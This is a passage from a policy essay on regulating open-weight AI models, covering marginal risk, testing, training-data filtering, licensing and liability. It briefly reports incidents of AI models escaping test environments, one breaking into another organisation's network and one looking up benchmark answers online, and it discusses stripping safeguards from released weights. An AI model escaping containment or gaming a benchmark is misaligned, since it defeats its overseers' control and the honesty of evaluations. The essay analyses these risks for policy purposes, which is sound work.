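But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes his argument, which starts from a maxim that attackers' problems are all technical. Defenders have other problems too. A hospital can't let an AI system rewrite its network if a mistake might shut down intensive care, whereas a criminal whose attack fails can try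 again. Chismon does not think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on.

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the attacking system was a closed model and the defenders used an open one, the reverse of what people usually expect. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that the closed model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

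Supporters of open weights can fairly cite the incident as evidence that a model can do harm even when its weights are private, and that open models are useful in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about what criminals would do with an equally capable published model. The attacking model escaped during a test, so its owner could shut it down and investigate. If its weights had been public, anyone with the hardware could have launched the same attack deliberately.

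Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking skill, had been released with open weights in April. He expected existing trends to accelerate, with more incidents but no sudden leap in danger. He pointed out that GLM 5.3 had reached a similar level and that little seemed to have changed. After a flood of serious software flaws in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead.

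The evidence so far is consistent with AI speeding up existing kinds of attack. Software companies were repairing flaws at record rates for months before officials saw a comparable rise in attacks, and those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Wide access to strong hacking models probably helps attackers more than defenders in the short term, with most of the harm falling on organisations that are slow to repair their systems. That could change as automated defences improve.

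### Biology: no update to install

The argument that access helps defenders is much weaker in biology. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A few months' warning between a closed model and an open one is therefore worth far less in biology than in software, where a company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight.

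It is unclear whether open models remove the obstacles to a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that the dangerous information these models could supply was already on the internet. They cited two studies that found language models gave people no significant advantage over web searches in finding it. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Someone who knows how to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and governments can intervene at those points.

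Those studies tested much weaker models, which mostly retrieved facts. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment might also help with laboratory work. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on SaferAI's biology tasks, which suggests that the old results are a poor guide to current models. The finding does not show that a novice could use GLM-5.2 to make a weapon, because the tasks were done on a computer and laboratory work is much harder to complete successfully.

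Biology also lacks the steady supply of incidents that lets cybersecurity officials at the NCSC watch attacks increase and adjust. The first clear evidence of danger might be a pandemic, so a government can't sensibly wait for it. The case for checking models before release is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, even though the evidence of actual misuse is weaker. Amodei wants his proposed safety tests to settle how much risk an open model adds.

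### When each release excuses the next

Once a model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next model's marginal risk. A series of releases can therefore add up to a large danger, even though each one looked acceptable.

Suppose the hospital from the invented example starts with a 10% chance of an attack, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 2 percentage points. Five publishers each release a model that adds 1 point. The regulator allows all five, and the hospital's chance of an attack rises to 15%.

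The hacking ability that anyone can download has risen considerably since July, though AISI thinks the lag behind closed models has broadly held. On AISI's 32-step network, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June and Kimi K3 averaged 17 a month or so later. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three harder simulated networks, the newest Kimi was the first open model to match a closed Anthropic model from June.

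Despite this objection, marginal risk is still useful for judging a single publisher's release, where comparing the model with what is already available is correct. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. Withholding Ergo would have denied attackers very little, unless it had a dangerous skill that a general score doesn't reflect.

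A government is in a different position because its rule will apply to a series of releases. It should compare what would happen over several years with and without the rule. It could also measure each new model against a fixed starting point, such as the hacking ability openly available at the start of 2026, so that gradual increases remain visible. The starting point would need some adjustment for better defences, since a model that exploits old flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix them.

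Publishers often also argue that a rival would release a similar model anyway. This prediction needs evidence that the rival has such a model and intends to publish it. Otherwise, two companies could each justify a release by pointing to the other.

Most of the added risk comes from the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous ability. As of late 2026, that model is usually Chinese. An American rule that bound only American publishers would therefore mostly restrict models like Ergo, which add little to what attackers can already download.

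## Which infrastructure-style duties can a publisher of weights carry out?

A power station's operator can carry out its safety duties for as long as the station runs, but the publisher of an open-weight model can carry out most of those duties only until it releases the weights. After that, the publisher still controls its own hosted service, but not the copies on other people's machines.

The table covers eight duties that governments place on operators of hazardous plants or that people have proposed for AI developers.

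| Duty | Before release | After release, on the publisher's own service | After release, on other people's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Never: the copies work without one |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Can test again, but can't act on the result |
| Safe design | Yes | Yes | Lasts until someone undoes it |
| Protection against theft | Yes | Only for unpublished versions | Never: anyone can have the file |
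| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Only incidents that other people reveal |
| Monitoring of use | Yes, in trials | Yes | Never on private machines |
| Correction of faults | Yes | Yes | Can offer a new version, but can't install it |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Never |

### Before the file goes out

A regulator can refuse to let a company publish a model, and the company then keeps the only copy. But once the weights are published, a licence doesn't give the regulator the continuing control it has over a power station. If a regulator revoked Moonshot's licence, it could close the company's hosted service and forbid its next release, but people could still run every copy of Kimi they had downloaded.

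Testing is the easiest infrastructure duty to transfer to publishers of weights, and governments can do it too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Publishers' own testing varies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Publishers have no shared standard for which test results should stop a release.

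Testers can judge an open model on what it can do once its safeguards are gone, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This avoids some people's objection that testing open models is pointless because a criminal will use a version without the safeguards the tester saw. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is a fair defence of safeguards, but the objection still applies to a test that relies on them.

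Publishing a model's weights removes the need to protect them from theft, but the publisher may still hold a more dangerous model that needs protection. Moonshot trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it released, and a thief who posted that version would defeat the purpose of holding it back. Similarly, a company that withholds a model because it failed a safety test must guard that model for as long as it keeps it.

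### After the file goes out

The publisher can still report incidents, provided it hears about them. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By then anyone could download the weights. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems during a security test, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public. Meta could still have switched that model off, but MacCarthy points out that it plans to publish the weights of the next version, and a disclosure that late would then come after people had downloaded them. For open-weight models, a reporting rule therefore needs to cover incidents during testing and set a reporting deadline that falls before release.

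A publisher can release corrected weights, but some users will keep running the faulty version, just as some car owners never respond to a recall. Unlike a car maker, the publisher has no registration records to identify who has a copy.

Publishers have some leverage over large hosts through their licences. The Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. These are commercial terms, but a similar agreement could require a host to pass on reports of abuse, install a corrected version or stop serving a dangerous one. Publishers would then regain some ability to monitor and withdraw the model where customers rent it. Such an agreement wouldn't affect companies that run Kimi K3 internally, whose use the licence doesn't restrict,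 or criminals who ignore licences.

### One decision in place of years of supervision

A nuclear regulator with doubts about a reactor can order extra inspections, limit its output or shut it down until the owner makes repairs. A regulator with doubts about publishing a model can only approve publication or delay it. The company can still publish a month later if the delay was a mistake, but nobody can undo a mistaken approval once the model is published.

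The decision also has to remain sound after later discoveries, such as new tools that make the model more dangerous. Under a 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models, developers would repeat their risk assessments when such information appears, and then update their safeguards. The developer of a closed model can do both, but a publisher of weights can only repeat the assessment, because it can't update the safeguards in anyone else's copy.

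A company can still perform all eight duties while it offers a model only through its own service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days. This is the closest equivalent to a trial period, and a law could set a minimum length for it. A minimum period would probably expose a model that escapes from tests or gives obviously dangerous answers. It would be less useful against patient criminals, who have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

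The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly reflects this limit. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models, because monitoring them after release is so difficult. Much therefore depends on whether the publisher's built-in safeguards still work once other people have the weights.

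### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most built-in safeguards suppress knowledge the model already has, and later modification can undo them. A publisher can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for biology.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, the researchers filtered out material related to biological threats, using fairly harmless topics as stand-ins for the truly dangerous ones.

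The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier then checked the rest, and those it flagged as too close to the forbidden subject were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers also used a simpler filter that removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8–9% of the total.

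The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they weren't given a list of possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

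O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone equipped to run a short attack could run a longer one for little extra money. They think the harder part would be getting good training material. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. If so, filtering would stop a lone amateur more reliably than a government laboratory.

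A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the models a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered ones could answer questions about it much as the ordinary one did. This matters because many AI agents now search the web for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document could also read it without the model's help. But a strong model could still explain a paper that its reader doesn't understand. Adding a second kind of safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of the subject, helped, but no combination the researchers tested withstood every attack.

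Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It did not reliably prevent general bad behaviour, such as producing abusive text. The experiment also measured factual knowledge, not laboratory skill, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times larger than the models tested. Even so, *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that, for narrow biological knowledge, a publisher can build in a safeguard that lasts much longer than a trained refusal.

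### Filtering hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in a far more powerful model, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws improved steadily during training. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model practised tasks and was rewarded for success. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

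It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

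Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score about 57 percentage points above Kimi K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, although it failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version. These scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone else fine-tuned it.

In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the hacking tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on a small simulated company network with no active defenders in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Each successful attack cost about $42.

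Filtering may have done less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, since someone who understands code well enough to repair it has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Moonshot also started filtering late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. We can't tell from the published scores which reason matters more. If it is the overlap, a publisher could remove much more hacking ability only by making the model worse at programming, which few publishers would accept.

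Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Few publishers have stated a release rule so clearly. But the rule sets its limit relative to the best closed models, so the permitted level of danger rises whenever those models improve. Maier suggests that other developers should publish the same comparison with and without filtering. It would be sensible for a regulator to require this, because it shows what a safeguard achieved, not just that one exists.

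### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. To offer them a fuller version, a company would have to train a second model at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way around this problem. The team came mainly from the research company AE Studio and included two researchers at Anthropic, which cited the work in July as a promising way to make open weights safer.

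Researchers divided a model into a large shared core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the core does so only part of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and still offer the complete model through its own service to customers it has checked.

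In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With modules removed, the model performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. One training run produced five versions that would otherwise have taken five runs.

The method also copes better than conventional filtering with imperfect labels, a serious problem when nobody can check billions of documents. The researchers left half of the training data unlabelled, then tested each model on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The conventionally filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The modular model did as well as one 60% of the way through, which is better but still far from ignorance of those subjects. Roland and colleagues suspect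 that small models owe much of their score on any subject to a general grasp of language, and the removal did become more effective as the models grew.

The largest model they trained had 5 billion parameters, about one six-hundredth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size. They don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant would affect the separation. Their attempts to restore deleted knowledge used about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that larger attempts would recover some of it. They also accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. The method is promising for biology, but nobody has shown that it could solve Moonshot's problem with hacking.

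### From licences to aircraft safety

Most publishers currently decide for themselves whether to filter and test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) made an early, detailed case for making such precautions a condition of a licence. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They compared frontier AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need government permission, report regularly and follow safety rules.

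A regulator could require a licence to release a model widely or a licence to develop it. Thieves could take a model before its release, and companies often use their models internally for months, so a check at release might come too late. Open weights are another reason to license development, because a publisher has to filter data before or during training. A regulator that first examines the finished model can only reject it or ask the company to repeat very expensive work.

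Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the riskiest models and warned that licensing could be an excessive burden for the AI systems of 2023. They also worried that regulators would lack expertise and come to depend on the companies they oversaw.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei argued that the time for binding rules had come because Claude Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do in cybersecurity. He had previously favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, because he thought nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

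Under his plan, independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be government officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to guard their weights and promptly report safety incidents.

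The comparison with aviation suits closed models better than open ones. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release or reverse it, and the FAA can do both with aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, it grounded the type in the United States for 20 months, starting in March 2019. A similar order against an open-weight model would stop the publisher and the large hosts from offering it, but would not stop people from running private copies.

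Other parts of aviation law fit open models better. Anderljung and colleagues mention the special certificates that allow companies to fly experimental aircraft under restrictions. Such flights resemble a hosted trial of a model before its weights are published. They also cite the American rules for dangerous germs and toxins, which require most people who possess these materials to register and accept inspections. Equivalent rules for weights would cover copies after release, but a model that people could download only after registering with the government would no longer be open in the usual sense.

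### Queues and delay

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls this kind of agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He predicts that models would wait for approval while China, which would not accept the same limits, moved ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

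Kahn replies that many industries do well under safety rules. San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and most people support licensing drivers. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation must destroy competition, but it barely addresses delay, which harms an AI company more than a restaurant because models go out of date so quickly.

Kimi's history suggests how long the wait is likely to be. AISI and its American counterpart did a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 before the weights came out. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared more than six weeks after the model's launch and nearly five weeks after the release of its weights. AISI had no deadline, so a mandatory test might be faster. But Moonshot replaced its best model after about three months, and a six-week wait would take about half that time. A publisher could reduce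 its losses by selling access to the hosted model while it waited.

The length of the queue would depend on the number of testers, and few exist. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan for regulation, finds that most of what such a system needs, including measurement methods and assessors, "has yet to be built". Authorised private testers would shorten the wait, but they might go easy on the companies that pay them. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning, because the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the plane's safety certification.

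Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals generally exempt smaller companies or less capable models. That exemption would cover most publishers, but not one whose open model approached the frontier.

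Released weights cannot be recalled, which strengthens the case for making open models queue for testing before release. It also makes the queue harder to keep short, because a cautious official will tend to ask for one more test. Fixed deadlines and published pass marks would limit the delays, but only if testers can agree on what to measure.

Sacks's argument about China is stronger. Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, but labelling content doesn't delay a release as safety testing would. Making only American publishers wait for safety testing would delay models like Ergo but not Kimi. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

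## Can rules on downstream applications control the risk instead?

Rules on downstream applications govern how people use a model, so they still apply after its weights are public. They can control much of the risk when businesses and public bodies use open-weight models openly, but they do little to stop a criminal who runs one in private.

Much of the necessary law already exists. Laws against discrimination, fraud and hacking apply whatever tools someone uses, and product liability makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Some newer laws add duties for deployers in high-stakes uses such as hiring, lending and medicine. The EU AI Act does this for the uses it classes as high-risk. A deployer might have to assess the risks in advance, tell people it is using AI, and have a person review important decisions.

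### What a publisher can't know

The main argument for regulating deployers is that a publisher can't foresee every use of its model, while a deployer knows the setting and can change it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument by comparing general-purpose models with older AI systems that did one job. A company that built software to score loan applicants knew what the software was for, often worked closely with the lender, and could test it against loans whose outcome was already known. The publisher of a general-purpose model has no single task to test. The same model might write children's stories, where the risk is unsuitable material, or draft legal documents, where it might invent a case or expose a client's secrets.

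A rule for the model itself has to ignore these differences. Regulators then rely on traits all models share, such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of how dangerous a particular use is. Rules tied to a technique also encourage companies to get the same result another way. When EU law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues think the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law was meant to control.

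Courts also rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't have anticipated. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. But Wang and colleagues still think publishers should bear some responsibility, because a few companies build the models that everyone else depends on, and those companies control what they release.

### A clinic that misjudges its patients

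Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on old referral letters and sells the result to a heart clinic, which uses it to sort new patients by urgency. In those letters, doctors often attributed women's chest pain to anxiety, and the model learns to do the same.

Use-based rules offer several chances to catch the problem. Before the sale, medical-device law may require the firm to show that its software sorts patients safely. The clinic can then run the software on past referrals and compare its rankings with what happened to the patients. If the software ranks women who later had heart attacks near the bottom, the clinic can refuse to buy it. The original publisher could hardly have found this fault, because it came from letters the publisher never saw.

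If the clinic misses the fault and starts using the software, a nurse who reads every low-ranked referral might still notice it. If nobody does and a woman has a heart attack while she waits, the clinic can look up how the model ranked her, switch the software off and recheck everyone else in the queue. A regulator can inspect the clinic and warn the firm's other customers. The patient can sue the clinic and the firm, which can both be found and are probably insured, and the firm can retrain the model on better data.

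These rules work reasonably well because the clinic and the firm are easy to find and have a lot to lose. They would work the same way if the model were closed. They are less effective against a fault in the original weights, since thousands of deployers would each have to discover it separately.

### An attacker nobody can identify

Now suppose a criminal downloads a version of the same model with the safeguards removed. He runs it on his own hardware, finds a server the clinic has neglected to update, encrypts the patients' records and demands a ransom.

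Nobody sees the attacker's requests to the model, and a law that required him to write an impact assessment would achieve nothing. Breaking into the clinic is a crime, but the police can act only if they identify him, and he may live in a country that won't extradite him. By the time they act, the clinic has lost its records.

The clinic can't identify the attacker, so it might sue the model's publisher instead. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that victims will often struggle to prove which open model an attacker used, whereas a closed provider's logs could help prove that its model was used. This gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, the riskier kind of release, because it makes the harm harder to trace to the developer.

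Rules for potential victims are more useful. A regulator can require clinics to install updates promptly and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. The NCSC found that such ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. A cloud company may also notice what an attacker is doing if he rents its computers. These measures reduce the damage from a published model without controlling who has it.

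### Stopping the harm at another stage

Wang and colleagues take this approach further. They want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain", meaning every step between someone's intention to cause harm and the harm itself, including steps that don't involve AI. Someone making a biological weapon, for example, has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, turn the sequence into a living organism, then grow, test and spread it. Governments can screen orders for dangerous biological materials, license researchers who work with them and enforce laboratory security rules, whichever model the person consulted.

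To find the best place to act, a regulator would identify what makes each step in making a weapon difficult, check which existing laws rely on that difficulty, and ask whether AI reduces it. A model might combine several steps into one, speed up the work, or suggest a weapon made from ingredients that nobody controls. Ingredient controls would still work against someone who had only learned faster, but not against someone who no longer needed the controlled ingredients.

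Rules on downstream applications work well against a private attacker who uses biology, because the attacker eventually needs something physical from someone else. They work less well against hacking, which may require only a computer, an internet connection and a target with an unpatched flaw.

Wang and colleagues accept that some dangers justify rules on the technology itself. They set three conditions for such rules: regulating uses must be impractical; the danger must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits must exceed the costs. The first condition holds for the private attacker. Whether the second holds depends largely on the marginal risk of a release.

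### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that lawmakers focus regulation more on the large companies that develop frontier AI and less on models and their uses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

Their example of a model-based law is California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

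Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the compute threshold. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data or a failed run that the developer had to restart. A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

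Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based law is Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. Organisations would have had to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and similar services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a small business. They also say the bill exempted users that the government classes as small businesses, but the point still holds for larger employers.

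They also argue that some dangers arise during training and that users can't detect or correct them. If a model tends to deceive or blackmail its user, regulating how that person uses it makes little sense.

Under their alternative, the law would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They don't settle what the company would have to do. It might regularly disclose dangerous abilities it had found, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or, at the extreme, accept the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. The law could cover everything the company does, including how it protects technical secrets and uses unreleased models. The spending threshold would also need revising less often, since the list of companies spending that much changes more slowly than the technology.

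The approach has a gap for open weights. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a company could publish one and still spend less than $1 billion that year. The law would almost certainly cover a company as large as Amazon, but it might not cover a smaller publisher, and a foreign one could be beyond its reach.

A lower or mixed trigger would help. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute or cost threshold, such as $100 million. This would include more of the serious publishers, but still not most modifiers, and it would bring back some of the measurement problems Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

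Their comparison with other industries also suits closed models better. They say regulating the organisation makes sense for banks, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. It makes less sense for drugs, because a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous through the maker's later conduct. Published weights are more like the drug, because supervising the company does not change the copies people already have.

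Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a manageable number of companies make such models. Beyond that, they doubt that restrictions on owning or using models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry about what such restrictions would mean for personal liberty. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

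### A duty for each kind of control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes dividing responsibility among everyone involved. Publishers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and download sites for showing where a file came from and that nobody had tampered with it. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

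Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many. He now prefers the example of cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

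The proposal works well for the clinic. A model can suggest moving a patient down the queue, but whoever sets up the software decides whether it can do so without a nurse's approval, whether it keeps a record and whether staff can reverse the change. The proposal works less well against the attacker, who controls all of those choices and wants to cause harm. The publisher may be the last person who can prevent that harm, just before releasing the model.

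Buytaert accepts this, and would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence of two things. The first is that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing tools already do. The second is that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just send people to another country or website for a similar model. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

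His second condition is sensible, and it would rule out blocking a model like Ergo when stronger ones are already available. The demand for clear evidence is harder to defend in biology, where the first clear evidence could be a pandemic. A government might reasonably delay a release on weaker evidence while it runs more tests.

### Who pays after someone changes the model

If the woman from the heart clinic sues, a court may have to decide whether the publisher, the software firm or the clinic caused her injury. Fine-tuning makes this difficult. An engineer can examine a supplier's failed brakes separately from the rest of the car. But as Wang and colleagues explain, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so nobody can neatly separate the publisher's part from the modifier's. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, therefore objects to laws that treat fine-tuning as ordinary use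 of a model.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose comparing the modified model with the original. An expert could give both the same 1,000 past referrals, 100 of them urgent. The table shows three invented results.

| Urgent cases the original misses | Urgent cases the modified version misses | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | The modifier |
| 20 | 20 | The publisher |
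| 10 | 20 | Both |

The comparison requires an untouched copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary public store of reference models. Keeping a copy is easier with open weights, because anyone can save the exact version the modifier started from, whereas a closed provider may have replaced its model by the time a case reaches court.

The results show what caused the error, but not necessarily who was at fault. A general-purpose model might be bad at sorting heart patients because its publisher never intended it for that. Hacker and Holweg accept that a publisher generally shouldn't pay for risks that arise only from a customer's particular use, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known weaknesses. The clinic could also be at fault if it ignored a warning or let the model make decisions unsupervised.

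The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will soon make some of these claims easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). If a defective component injures someone, the victim can claim full compensation from either the component's maker or the company that built it into a product.

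A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer under the directive. The EU's AI Office has suggested judging changes to a model partly by whether they used at least a third of the original training compute. Hacker and Holweg would also consider whether the change made the model more dangerous, because removing safeguards takes very little compute. In their view, the heart clinic's supplier could therefore count as a manufacturer after fairly little fine-tuning.

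The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product, the company, not the original author, is liable for its defects. A university that gives away a model would probably benefit from this exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not, since the directive can cover free products supplied in the course of business.

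The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. The woman could claim for her heart attack, but another patient who suffered discrimination but no injury would have to rely on other laws. The clinic couldn't recover the cost of its encrypted records under the directive, which protects people, not companies.

American law is less settled. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability probably doesn't apply to a model released without a commercial motive. The publisher could still be liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests that would have exposed a danger. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that publishers should owe that duty even when they give something away, just as charities have to avoid injuring people.

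In a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a court also let claims proceed against Google as a maker of component parts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Google had supplied specialised computing that the court considered more than an ordinary business service. The ruling suggests that companies further up the supply chain can be held liable, but a publisher of open weights that has never dealt with a deployer is in a stronger legal position than Google was.

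Publishers have other defences. Open-source licences nearly always disclaim liability, and a publisher can argue that it had no control over what others did with its model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) conclude that releasing dangerous weights may carry the least legal risk, even though it is the hardest kind of openness to reverse.

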